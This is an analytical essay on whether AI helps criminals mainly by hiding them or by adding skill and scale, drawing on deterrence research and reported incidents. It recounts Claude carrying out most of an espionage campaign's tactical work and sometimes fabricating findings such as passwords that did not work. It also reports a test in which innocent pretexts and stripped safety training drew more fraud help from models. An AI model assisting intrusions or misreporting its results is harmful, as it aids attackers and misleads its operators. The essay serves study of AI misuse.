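# Does AI help criminals mainly by making them harder to trace?

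## From offence to punishment: what being traced involves

Criminals use generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, to commit fraud, blackmail and computer intrusion. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes executives who sent millions to fraudsters and ordinary people who paid impostors posing as a relative. These tools can help offenders do more, and can also help them stay unidentified. Many are cheap, need no technical skill and can be used anonymously, and Bengio and colleagues count the difficulty of tracing AI-made content to its maker among the main problems for policymakers. The question is whether AI helps criminals mainly by making them harder to trace, or whether that is a side benefit of tools that criminals value more for other reasons.

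An invented case helps to separate the two. A man in one country wants to steal the savings of pensioners in another. He writes to them posing as their bank, but his English is poor and most of them realise the letter is fake. A chatbot now writes the letter for him in clear, polite English, along with a thousand more, each with the right name and town. When a pensioner agrees to move money to a "safe" account, it goes to one that the man opened over video using an AI-generated face and a made-up name.

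The better letter is an example of *capability uplift*, which lets an offender do things they otherwise could not do, or could not do as well. The extra thousand letters are *scale uplift*, which lets an offender commit the same offence more often, faster or more cheaply. The false face is *concealment uplift*, which makes it less likely that anyone will connect the offence to the offender.

In real cases, one use of AI can fit several labels. The false face also gets him a bank account he could not otherwise have opened, so it adds capability. The clean English persuades pensioners, but it also removes mistakes that might have hinted at his first language. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* combines the effects in its opening warning that criminals may become "faster, more difficult to detect, and harder to stop". Its research plan then separates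 better criminal tactics from faster, automated and larger-scale crime, and has no separate heading for concealment.

### Four links

Four things have to happen, in order, before the fraudster can be sentenced. First, somebody has to notice the fraud (*detection*). This can fail because victims of AI-enabled fraud are often too embarrassed to report it. Second, investigators have to tie the fraud to someone (*attribution*). Third, they have to reach him, and he lives abroad, perhaps in a country that does not extradite its citizens. Finally, a prosecutor has to prove in court that he did it, and the defence may simply say that somebody else used the laptop.

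The punishment that an offender can expect from one offence is the product of those four chances and the penalty:

expected punishment = P(detection) × P(attribution) × P(reaching the person) × P(proof) × penalty

Each probability is conditional on the links before it, so P(attribution) is the chance of naming the offender once someone has noticed the offence. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on punishment and crime, Nagin builds the certainty of punishment in the same way, from the chances of apprehension, prosecution, conviction and sanction. The version above splits apprehension into its parts because most of the argument about AI concerns that stage.

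Because the terms multiply, reducing any one of them reduces the expected punishment in proportion. Halving the chance of attribution halves it, as does halving the chance that the police reach the offender after naming him. If one term is close to zero, improving the others achieves very little. Identifying a fraudster with certainty barely changes his expected punishment if no court can reach him.

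The formula treats all links alike, but real offenders may not respond to them equally. Nagin sees no reason in principle why equal changes in each probability should deter equally, since each stage brings its own harms. A person can lose a job and friends over an arrest, whatever the court decides later. The formula also covers only a single offence. A man who sends a thousand more letters runs the risk a thousand more times, and one careful victim may be enough to lead the police to his other offences.

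### What each kind of help is worth to the offender

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard way to set the risk of punishment against the rewards of crime. In Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The expected utility of an offence is

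EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence (including any thrill), f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the overall probability of conviction, and U turns income into satisfaction. The probability p is the product of the probabilities of the four links.

The three uplifts enter this expression in different places. Capability uplift raises Y, because more pensioners believe the letter, and concealment uplift lowers p. Scale uplift cuts the time and money each attempt takes, which makes the offence more attractive compared with other uses of the offender's time.

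If the offender is indifferent to risk, the expression reduces to Y − pf, the takings minus the expected punishment. Perfect concealment would reduce p to zero, so it can never be worth more to him than pf, while the gain from increasing Y has no such limit. If p is already small, concealment gains him little. For property crime in the United States, police often clear fewer than 15% of recorded offences, according to Arnold Ventures' *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*.

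This seems to count against the idea that concealment is AI's main help to criminals, but Becker includes the earnings a prisoner forgoes in the punishment, f. Prison therefore costs more to a person who could earn more outside. If we count criminal earnings too, a fraudster who earns more because of AI has more to lose from arrest than before, so hiding is worth more to him. The uplifts can thus increase each other's value, and adding up their separate values may miss part of what AI does for him.

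### A tool, an account, a group, a person

"Attribution" can mean identifying any of several things, and people who claim that AI makes it harder or easier often don't specify which. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. For fraud and cybercrime in general, four levels are more useful: the tool, the account, the group and the person.

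In the pensioner case, an analyst might show that a language model wrote the letters, but everyone who uses that model would still be a suspect. The bank can identify the account that received the money, but the account isn't in a real person's name. Shared wording or payment routes might link a hundred letters to the same gang. None of this is enough to put anyone on trial, because a court needs an identified person to charge.

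A well-documented espionage case shows how far apart the levels of attribution can be. In 2013 the security company Mandiant traced a long series of intrusions to China. It identified the internet addresses of the machines that controlled the attack, matched the online persona "ugly gorilla" to a man named Wang Dong, and named a unit of the Chinese army as the party behind him. An investigation could have stopped at any of those points and still announced an attribution.

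Lin holds that all attribution judgments carry some uncertainty, and that attackers cannot be fully confident of staying hidden either. Naming an attacker is also separate from making them answer for the attack. In a background paper on cyber operations by states and criminals, Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut describe governments that work with private experts to identify attackers "and then hold them to account", a process with legal and political parts as well as technical ones.

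### Traces that find a suspect and traces that test the case

Forensic scientists use the word *trace* for a remnant of a presence or an activity, such as a fingerprint or a login record. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) sorts traces by how investigators use them. An *investigative trace* narrows the pool of suspects or identifies one. An *evaluative trace* helps prove or disprove the case against a suspect the police have already found.

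In one of their examples of image-based sexual abuse, a person secretly films a partner during sex and uploads the recording after the relationship ends. The film shows the flat they shared and the culprit's tattoos, and its metadata may reveal more. These details lead investigators to the culprit. If the culprit instead makes a fake video from ordinary photographs that the victim had posted online, nothing in the video points to its maker, and anyone with an internet connection could have made it. If the police have some other reason to search the culprit's phone, they may find the software, the source photographs and a copy of the video. Those traces can help to convict the culprit, but the police could not have used them to work out whose phone to search.

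Investigative traces raise the chance of attributing an offence to a person, and evaluative traces raise the chance of proving it. AI can make attribution less likely and proof more likely in the same case. Punishment requires both, so even plentiful evidence on a suspect's laptop is no use until someone has a reason to open it. Wyss and colleagues think the balance favours the abuser. Their argument rests on four constructed scenarios based on earlier research and reported cases, and they do not count how investigations ended.

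Whether a record is an investigative or an evaluative trace depends on who sees it first. Records of payments to an AI service are evaluative if detectives ask for them after they have a suspect, but they would be investigative if the company noticed the misuse and gave the police a name.

### How much the risk of arrest matters

The idea that a likely punishment deters better than a harsh one goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Cesare Beccaria. Becker interpreted it in economic terms. If offenders respond more to a rise in the probability of punishment (p) than to an equal percentage rise in its severity (f), they must on balance like risk. Daniel Nagin narrowed the claim in a 2013 review that is now the usual reference. He concluded that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, but that there is little evidence that certainty at later stages does, such as the chance of prison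 after conviction.

Evidence that harsher punishment deters crime is thin at best. Nagin reports that longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect, and that young people in Florida did not offend measurably less on turning 18, when they became subject to the harsher adult courts. The effect was larger under California's "three strikes" law, where people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, but the cost of sentences of 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviews the economics literature and similarly finds considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

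Research on street crime supports the claim that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, but the claim is a less reliable guide to crime committed at a distance, such as online fraud. Most of the good evidence concerns police whom offenders can see. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud was less affected. Nagin believes that police deter mainly as sentinels, by standing where a crime might otherwise happen, and he finds only limited evidence that catching people afterwards deters others. Online fraud has few such sentinels, and hiding from investigators matters only after the offence.

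A Danish study of DNA registration is more directly relevant because it isolates the effect of being easier to identify. In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø used a 2005 reform that raised the share of charged offenders in the police database from 4% to almost 40% within months. People charged just before and just after the reform were otherwise similar. Registration cut reoffending in the first year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%.

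There was a difficulty in measuring this, since a database that catches more offenders also makes more of their crimes visible. Anker and colleagues got round it by looking separately at charges that police filed too soon after the crime for a DNA match to have played any part. Those charges could reflect only a change in behaviour. Registration made police 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to identify the offender, and over three years each 1% rise in that probability went with about 2.7% less crime. (They call it the probability of "detection". In the terms used above it is attribution to a person.)

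If being easier to identify reduces crime that much, it is reasonable to infer that being harder to identify would increase it somewhat, but the study did not test this. Its subjects had all been charged by the police once already, and the crimes that fell were property, weapon and violent crimes, in which an offender may leave DNA behind.

In *Getting Deterrence Right*, Mears and Stafford (2025) are more sceptical about deterrence research as a whole. They argue that every real punishment combines certainty, severity and speed, while most studies examine only one of these, usually certainty. They think it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters at all.

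### The risk that offenders believe in

An offender acts on his own estimate of p, which may be quite inaccurate. *Reassessing the Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2022) compared how people ranked the certainty, severity and speed of punishments with the actual rankings, and the two did not correspond. Lochner (2003), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, found that young American men's beliefs about arrest were somewhat related to local arrest rates but largely idiosyncratic. Their beliefs changed in response to their own record of crimes and arrests. Apel (2022), in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, describes people as somewhat better informed. They know the legal penalties imperfectly, but they respond to changes in enforcement that affect them and learn from other people's experience as well as their own.

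AI could embolden offenders without protecting them. A fraudster may feel safer because he thinks his chatbot is private, even though the company that runs it stores everything he types. The reverse could also happen if a tool hides him well but he doesn't trust it. When the real chance of being traced falls, investigators identify a smaller share of offenders. More people attempt crimes when they believe that chance has fallen, whether or not it has, so evidence of one change is only weak evidence of the other.

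### What "main" could mean

Suppose all of this were measurable. There would still be three ways to say which uplift is the main one.

"Mainly" could refer to the most common use, measured by counting what offenders ask AI to do. Perhaps the pensioner fraudster, like most such fraudsters, uses it nearly every day to polish letters and only once to make a fake face. It could also refer to the largest gain per offence. The fake face might matter most there, because without an account in a false name he would have to take the money in his own. Or it could refer to the largest added harm, meaning the losses victims would not have suffered if the offender had had no AI. If the extra thousand letters deceive ten more pensioners, scale may come first by this measure, even though each letter adds almost nothing.

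The harm AI adds is probably what most people care about, and it is also the hardest to estimate because it requires guessing what the same offenders would have done without AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found too little systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime to show how much AI adds to the overall risk. They judged that AI had so far mostly sped up or scaled existing methods of cyberattack, and warned that better detection might explain part of the recorded rise in attacks.

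## The case that concealment is the main help

Some crimes take little skill or equipment. Anyone with a phone can film a stranger in a changing room, and anyone can write a threatening message. A tool that makes people more capable gives little help to someone tempted to do either. But if he is holding back because he fears arrest, a tool that removes that risk by concealing him also removes his reason for holding back.

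The parts of this case come from criminologists, forensic scientists and security analysts, most of whom were answering other questions. No single author makes the whole case.

### Crimes that need little skill

Even computer crime often takes very little technical skill. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how specialists began renting out criminal tools as services, so that a gang can now run some kinds of attack with a few low-paid employees who have almost no technical skill. *Tracking the unseen*, an essay by Doyle and Moschetta on the cost of cybercrime, traces the same shift over more than a decade, as skilled criminals stopped carrying out attacks themselves and started selling services to others.

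AI helps a beginner less when the skill it offers is already for sale. Hughes and colleagues looked for evidence that AI helps beginners in a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that low-skilled users got little out of AI coding assistants compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation. Those who benefited could mostly program already. The latest posts they quote date from the end of 2025, so the finding may not hold for newer models.

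If the skills are easy to acquire, something else must keep most people out of cybercrime, but it need not be fear of being caught. Hughes and colleagues point to the dull work of running a criminal business, such as administration, managing customers and cashing out. Doyle and Moschetta describe groups of hackers in their late teens and twenties who are increasingly willing to take risks. Earlier cybercriminals generally avoided crimes that directly killed or injured people, because those attract the police, but disrupting hospitals has now become common. People who worry so little about the police have less reason to value concealment.

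Concealment would help even offenders who never think about the risk, because an offender whom the police fail to identify stays free to offend again. The case for concealment therefore doesn't depend only on offenders' fear of being caught.

### Accomplices who might talk

An accomplice can boast, quarrel over money or give evidence in return for a lighter sentence, and large online frauds involve many accomplices. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes romance-baiting scams, in which a fraudster wins a victim's trust and then takes their money, often through a fake investment platform. Crime syndicates run these scams as hierarchical businesses, with separate divisions for different scams, specialist technical teams, and compounds that house and feed the staff. People on the inside do sometimes talk, including trafficking victims from compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar whom the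 study quotes.

AI could take over much of a criminal gang's work. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 experts on online harms, including scams, child abuse and extremism. The experts said that a romance scammer who once had time to message a few people can now oversee chatbots that message many more. Hughes and colleagues imagine this leading to a "crime-gang-in-a-box", software that lets one person do the work of a gang.

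Unlike a human accomplice, a chatbot cannot make a deal with a prosecutor, although the company that runs it may keep the conversations. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that the actions of an AI agent with no identifier might leave no records linking them to the user.

It is less clear that accomplices increase the risk of arrest, an idea criminologists call the *group hazard*. Lantz (2020), in *Co-Offending and Arrest*, found in US police data that people who committed robbery or homicide with others were more likely to be arrested, but people who committed assault with others were less likely to be. Ouellet, Boivin and colleagues (2013), in *Friends With(out) Benefits*, note that accomplices may inform to protect themselves, but also that criminal networks supply steady, well-paid opportunities with a fairly low risk of arrest. *An empirical examination of the group hazard hypothesis*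 (2026) used a survey of school pupils in 31 countries and found that police were more likely to find out about group offences. It excluded hacking because hacking probably comes to light in other ways, so it provides little evidence about online crime.

Workers in the scam compounds can inform on the gang, but managers secure protection from local authorities, which a lone fraudster using chatbots would lack. A gang leader might also replace his staff simply because software costs less than food and lodging. The main help would then be scale uplift, and having fewer people who could inform on him would be a side benefit.

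So far the replacement is mostly hypothetical. Hughes and colleagues expect even a highly automated gang to need some human labour, and they found little evidence on the forums that AI had caused widespread disruption.

### What AI takes out of the evidence

Wyss and colleagues give the most detailed account of how AI removes traces of an offender from the evidence. They compare four kinds of image-based sexual abuse before and after generative AI. In one, the offender is a former partner, whose flat and tattoos might identify them in a real video but do not appear in the fake one.

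In *sextortion*, an offender threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim meets his demands. Previously he had to obtain the images, typically by meeting the victim on a dating platform, moving to a messaging service and exchanging pictures. The longer they talked, the more chances he had to reveal who he was. Each platform also held different registration details, which investigators could compare. With AI, he can make a fake from a photograph on social media and send the threat without talking to the victim first.

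Voyeurism used to require the offender, or at least his camera, to be near the victim. He might leave fingerprints on a hidden camera, or a security camera might record him. An offender who uses AI to remove the clothes from someone's holiday photo never has to go near that person.

AI makes the least difference to *cyberflashing*, the sending of unsolicited sexual images. Offenders could already crop their pictures and use fake accounts, and the traces most likely to identify them come from the sending rather than the picture. A synthetic image does remove one clue, since police can link cases when an offender sends the same picture of himself to several people.

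| Offence | Traces that vanish | Traces that stay | New traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing explicit images | The culprit's body and home; the original recording's metadata | Time of upload; the platform's data on the account | Generation software and source photos on the culprit's devices; accounts with AI services |
| Sextortion | Long conversations; registration details on several platforms | The threat and the demand for payment | The AI service's records, including payments |
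| Voyeurism | Fingerprints; security footage of the culprit | Images on the culprit's phone | Apps on the phone; the AI service's record of requests, images and internet addresses |
| Cyberflashing | The culprit's own body; repeated images that link cases | Traces from the sending | None that Wyss and colleagues identify |

Most of the traces that disappear when offenders use AI are ones that would help investigators find a suspect, while most of the new traces help them weigh the evidence against someone they already suspect. But AI changes little about the last steps of the offence. The offender still has to upload the video, send the threat or collect the money, and each of these can leave a trace.

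Making an offence easier can also make the offender harder to find. Previously, a culprit needed either access to intimate images or the skill to fake them, so there were fewer possible suspects. Wyss and colleagues point out that almost anyone could now be responsible. The victim may still have a good idea who did it, since partners and former partners are the most common perpetrators of this kind of abuse, but suspicion may not be enough for the police to search the suspect's phone.

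These scenarios support the claim that AI can hide an offender, but they don't show how that benefit compares with others. Wyss and colleagues conclude that AI helps abusers by "making perpetration easier, and the perpetrator harder to trace", but they don't argue that the second effect matters more.

Offenders also leave traces in their habits, such as the way they write. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026), which uses writing style to link sellers on illegal markets, warns that sellers may increasingly use language models to disguise their style. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that paraphrasing a text lowers the risk that its author will be identified but does not remove it.

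Hackers can vary their code in a similar way. A Lawfare column from August 2026 describes a hacking group that uses AI to produce more families of malware, which makes its attacks harder to discover and attribute. AI also helps the group recover after analysts publish its methods, so exposure that would once have set it back significantly now delays it relatively little. That advantage comes from speed, and the group would have it even if everyone knew who was responsible.

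### Attributing an attack to a government

The opinion article *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) applies the concealment argument to states. Lee, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. One reason is that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products, so investigators lack information they might have if the attackers used a model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

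Lee's most striking example is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Over four days, the attackers used up to eight AI agents to map 21 government systems, break into at least 85 accounts and take more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, could not determine which model the attackers had used.

That was a failure to identify the tool used in the attack, and identifying it might still have told Taiwan little about the attacker. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the model's country of origin does not reveal the user's. In August the Taiwanese company TeamT5 linked a separate set of attacks to Chinese state-affiliated groups using DeepSeek and other open models. Analysts could still connect those attacks to a state, and the change they measured was in the groups' volume of attacks, which had more than doubled.

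Deterring a state requires tracing an attack to its government, because the government decides whether to attack. Arresting a fraudster stops his crimes, at least for a while, but a government can replace a hacker who works for it and is unlikely to hand him over for trial. The government has a reason to stop only if it expects consequences for itself, such as sanctions, retaliation or the loss of equipment it relies on.

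Contracts, targets and shared equipment may implicate a government even if nobody knows who typed the commands. Naming the hacker is not enough to implicate the government, because it can claim that he acted alone. AI could make that claim more believable if it gives ordinary criminals abilities that once suggested a state was involved.

In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains of two hacking platforms built by a Chinese contractor group. The group worked for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The seizure targeted the operation and did not depend on putting anyone on trial. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China* places it alongside two earlier actions. In 2024 US authorities disabled a network of thousands of infected devices, and in 2025 they removed malware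 from more than 4,000 American computers.

The contractor group had operated since 2018, and Lee notes that its engineers built their scanning platform years before anyone considered using AI agents for such work. Hackers could therefore work for a state for years without AI to hide them.

Attribution may not be the main obstacle to deterring attacks. Taiwan's National Security Bureau logged 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. Lee heard the earlier figure in almost every meeting on a visit to Taiwan in July 2026, but saw no proportionate response. Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude in *The Cyber Gap* that the United States lacks a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking and should impose consequences for Chinese operations. If a government goes unpunished even when its victims know who attacked them, hiding adds little to its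 safety. Doubts about attribution may partly explain why victims respond so weakly, but Lee's examples do not establish that.

Speed may matter more to such attackers. An earlier Lawfare column describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, in which its model Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work independently. The system worked far faster than human hackers could and attacked several targets in parallel. Neither advantage depends on hiding who ordered the campaign.

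### From "harder to trace" to "main help"

Even if AI makes offenders harder to trace, it may help them more in other ways. The argument therefore also needs to show that the lower risk of being traced leads to more harm than the accompanying gains in capability and scale.

Becker's model suggests where that premise is plausible. An offender who is indifferent to risk acts if his gain (Y) exceeds the chance of punishment (p) times its cost to him (f), so p must be below Y/f. A voyeur who values an image at $100 and expects punishment to cost him $20,000 would act only if he thought the chance of punishment was below 0.5%. If he puts the risk of hiding a camera at 5%, he stays away. A tool that doubled the image's value to him would raise his limit only to 1%, so he would still stay away. If a tool let him make an image at home at a risk of 0.1%, he would act, because that is below his original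 limit.

A fraudster abroad might take $5,000 from each victim and face a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $50,000. He would commit the fraud at any risk below 10%, so he is already offending. Perfect concealment would save him $500 per victim in expected punishment, while doubling his takings would bring him another $5,000.

The figures are invented, but they show why the answer may differ between crimes. Concealment is most likely to be the main help where the reward is small and the offender used to run a high risk, perhaps because he had to be physically present or the victim knew him. The case is weaker for fraud from abroad, where the risk was often low before AI. Even for the voyeur, the calculation works only if he believes AI has made him safer and fear was holding him back.

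Specialists on online harms do not seem to see concealment as the main change. Kelley and colleagues grouped 43 experts' comments on how AI helps attackers into five themes: scale and speed, lower barriers to entry, better messaging, a worse information environment, and harmful relationships with chatbots. None of these is about hiding who is responsible. The experts did discuss material that slips past content moderation, but failing to detect material is different from failing to trace who made it. One expert on scams imagined people who had never committed fraud seeing how easy it had become and thinking, "Why don't I just do it?" In this example, effort had held people back rather than fear of the police. However, the experts chose what to emphasise in the workshops, and the study did not measure how often investigations failed.

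Better evidence would come from crimes that the offender could have committed without AI. Cyberflashing is close to this, because someone who already has explicit pictures of himself gains little from a synthetic one except anonymity. AI changes cyberflashing little, though possibly because such offenders were already hard to identify.

The former partner would be a better test. If he has a real recording and publishes a fake instead, concealment is a likely motive. If he has no recording, AI has given him an ability he lacked, and anonymity is a side effect. Wyss and colleagues do not count how many culprits fall into each group, so their scenarios cannot show which kind of help matters more.

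## The case that capability and scale are the main help

Many would-be fraudsters and hackers, like the former partner who has no recording to publish, may lack the means to commit the crime. They have little to fear from the police of another country, but they can't write the code or don't have time to message a thousand people.

On this view, AI helps criminals mainly by letting them carry out attacks beyond their own skill (capability uplift) and by providing cheap labour for crimes they already know how to commit (scale uplift). Capability uplift is harder to prove because it depends on what the offender could have done without AI, which outsiders rarely know. Proving scale uplift only requires showing that the same work now takes less time or money.

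### Attacks beyond the attacker's skill

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers were using its coding tool to break into organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

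In this campaign, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further in, and which data to take. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept notes so that one operator could take over from another. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

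Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it told them, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less well-funded groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. That may be right, but GTG-1002 was well resourced and professional by Anthropic's account. It mostly used freely available security-testing tools, and its own development work went into connecting them to Claude. A group like that could probably have made the same break-ins with enough trained staff, so AI mainly saved it labour. The same help would give new capabilities to a gang that could never have hired those staff,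 although beginners would also find it harder to notice when Claude was wrong.

A case Google reported in September 2026 seems at first to fit the capability claim better, because the attackers appear to have been ordinary criminals. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how they broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions. With little further input, the chatbot planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login details. The attackers compromised thousands of logins in under six hours. Google's researchers say AI lets attackers work at a scale more typical of larger groups, such as those linked to governments.

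How much capability this added depends on who the attackers were, and accounts of the report differ on that. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* mentions only a suspected financially motivated actor. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* names TeamPCP, a group that has been compromising widely used software repositories since March 2026 and writes its own malware. If TeamPCP was responsible, the attackers were already skilled and gained speed rather than skill.

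Google's other examples also seem to show AI saving labour more than adding new abilities. State-backed groups used it to translate messages, research targets and invent online personas. Mitchell reports that this made influence operations more productive but had not yet greatly expanded what they could do.

Newer models may strengthen the capability claim. On 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, told them to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Researchers got this result, and it doesn't show that criminals can get the same performance from the models they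 have. But it does make evidence from 2025 a poor guide to what beginners will be able to do in 2027.

### Cheap labour for familiar crimes

The NCSC has been more definite about scale. At the start of November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. He said the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit in far greater numbers, and was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of weaknesses that software companies were finding.

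Three weeks later the agency announced that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to attackers combining software built for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working without such software, these systems work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run.

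The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools these AI agents used gave a typical attacker nothing they couldn't already get. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But it also credited the software with "an uplift in capability". The advantages it listed were mostly speed, persistence and low cost, which this report counts as scale uplift.

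Scale and capability are sometimes hard to separate, though. The NCSC says that AI can find in minutes a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A patient human could have found the same key, but if no attacker would have spent that long looking, AI has in effect made a new attack possible.

In *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2026* (2026), the Dutch Public Prosecution Service and the police also describe AI as a catalyst that increases the speed and scale of attacks. They warn that criminal use of AI is "no longer hypothetical" and could be very disruptive.

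Police and prosecutors have to identify offenders, so they have good reason to complain if AI is making that harder. Yet the monitor's main conclusion about AI doesn't mention difficulty identifying offenders. The monitor does treat anonymity as a problem, and it recommends legally requiring companies that rent out servers to verify their customers' identities and banning them from accepting cryptocurrency for a customer's first payment. This suggests that the Dutch authorities think hosting and payments do more than AI to help criminals hide, although policy proposals are only indirect evidence of what goes wrong in investigations.

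### Why higher takings would not settle it

Comparing the takings of scams that use AI with those of scams that don't might be a more direct way to measure AI's contribution, but other differences between the gangs would probably distort the result. A large gang with money for staff, stolen data and software would earn more than a small one even without AI, and it may also be more likely to buy AI tools.

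Suppose there are equal numbers of large and small gangs. Large gangs make $1 million per scam and small gangs make $100,000, and AI makes no difference to either. If 80% of the large gangs use AI but only 20% of the small ones do, the average takings are

with AI: 0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $100,000 = $820,000

without AI: 0.2 × $1,000,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 = $280,000

Scams that use AI would seem almost three times as profitable, even though AI had added nothing. A fairer comparison would follow the same gangs before and after adopting AI, or match gangs of similar size. Companies that sell fraud protection can win customers with alarming figures, so their comparisons need particular care.

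Even a reliable figure for extra profit would not show which kind of help produced it. A gang might earn more because its messages are more convincing or because it sends more of them. It might also earn more because concealment keeps its false accounts open longer.

### What models give a would-be fraudster

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested the capability claim more directly by asking models for help with romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*). They divided each crime into six stages: planning, gathering information, falsification, deceiving the victim, evasion and scaling up. For each stage they wrote an opening request and a follow-up. One version stated the criminal purpose openly, while another asked for the same information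 under an innocent pretext. Police and policy officials who work on fraud and cybercrime checked that the scenarios were realistic.

Mai and colleagues put these requests to 14 language models in various configurations and collected 20,088 replies. Another model graded each reply from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first, actionability, measures how ready the reply is for use in a crime. A refusal scores 1, generic information 2, a working draft 3 and finished material 4. The second, information access, measures how far the reply goes beyond what experts thought an ordinary web search would provide.

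| | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Replies scoring 1 or 2, all models | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Replies scoring 4 or more, all models | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Replies scoring 4 or more, models with safety training stripped out | 22.5% | 10.7% |
| Average gain from an innocent pretext | 0.86 points | 1.20 points |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave little practical help with complex crimes. Part of the reason is that many of them refused. The model with the highest predicted score for actionability was a small one with its safety training removed, and larger or newer models did not consistently score higher. A low score may therefore reflect refusal rather than inability. An offender who switches to a model that doesn't refuse will get more help, though in this test even those models produced finished material less than a quarter of the time.

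The results count against large capability uplift from the text models of 2025, but the study leaves a lot untested. Many reported AI frauds use synthetic images or video, which the test didn't cover. Mai and colleagues also had no comparison group attempting the tasks without AI. They measured the quality of the replies, so we don't know how much a reply that scored 3 would help a beginner. The models they tested are also older than the ones that solved the institute's hacking test.

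The test is even less informative about scale. A ready-made letter scores 4 however many copies the fraudster needs and however much time it saves him. Only the top two grades, for tools that can carry out tasks themselves, directly reflect automation. Mai and colleagues cite a similar criticism by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who argued in 2025 that evaluations can misjudge risk if they measure only what models can do and ignore lower costs and the ability to reach more victims. Low scores are therefore compatible with the NCSC's view of AI as cheap labour for familiar attacks.

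### The missing measurement of concealment

The evasion stage is the closest that Mai and colleagues come to measuring how much AI helps criminals with concealment. It covers requests for help working out what triggers an alert or how to look like a legitimate customer. These requests mostly concern avoiding detection rather than preventing a crime from being traced to a person.

One request in the chief-executive scenario, about software for researching a target without leaving obvious digital footprints, does come closer to attribution. The same model refused it in one run and gave technical details in another. But the main analysis compares models, types of fraud, types of offender and ways of asking, not the six stages, so the evasion scores can't be separated from the average.

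A proper test of concealment uplift would need investigators as well as models. Volunteers could stage the same mock fraud, half with AI and half without, and trained investigators could then try to identify who was responsible. If they identified 30 of the 100 volunteers who worked without AI and 20 of the 100 who used it, the concealment uplift would be 10 percentage points. The earlier evaluations that Mai and colleagues review instead test things like phishing messages, voice cloning and help with cyberattacks.

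Researchers have measured what models can do for an offender, and security agencies have described how fast and how often attackers now strike, but neither group has measured how much harder AI makes it to identify the person responsible. The lack of a measurement doesn't mean the effect is small.

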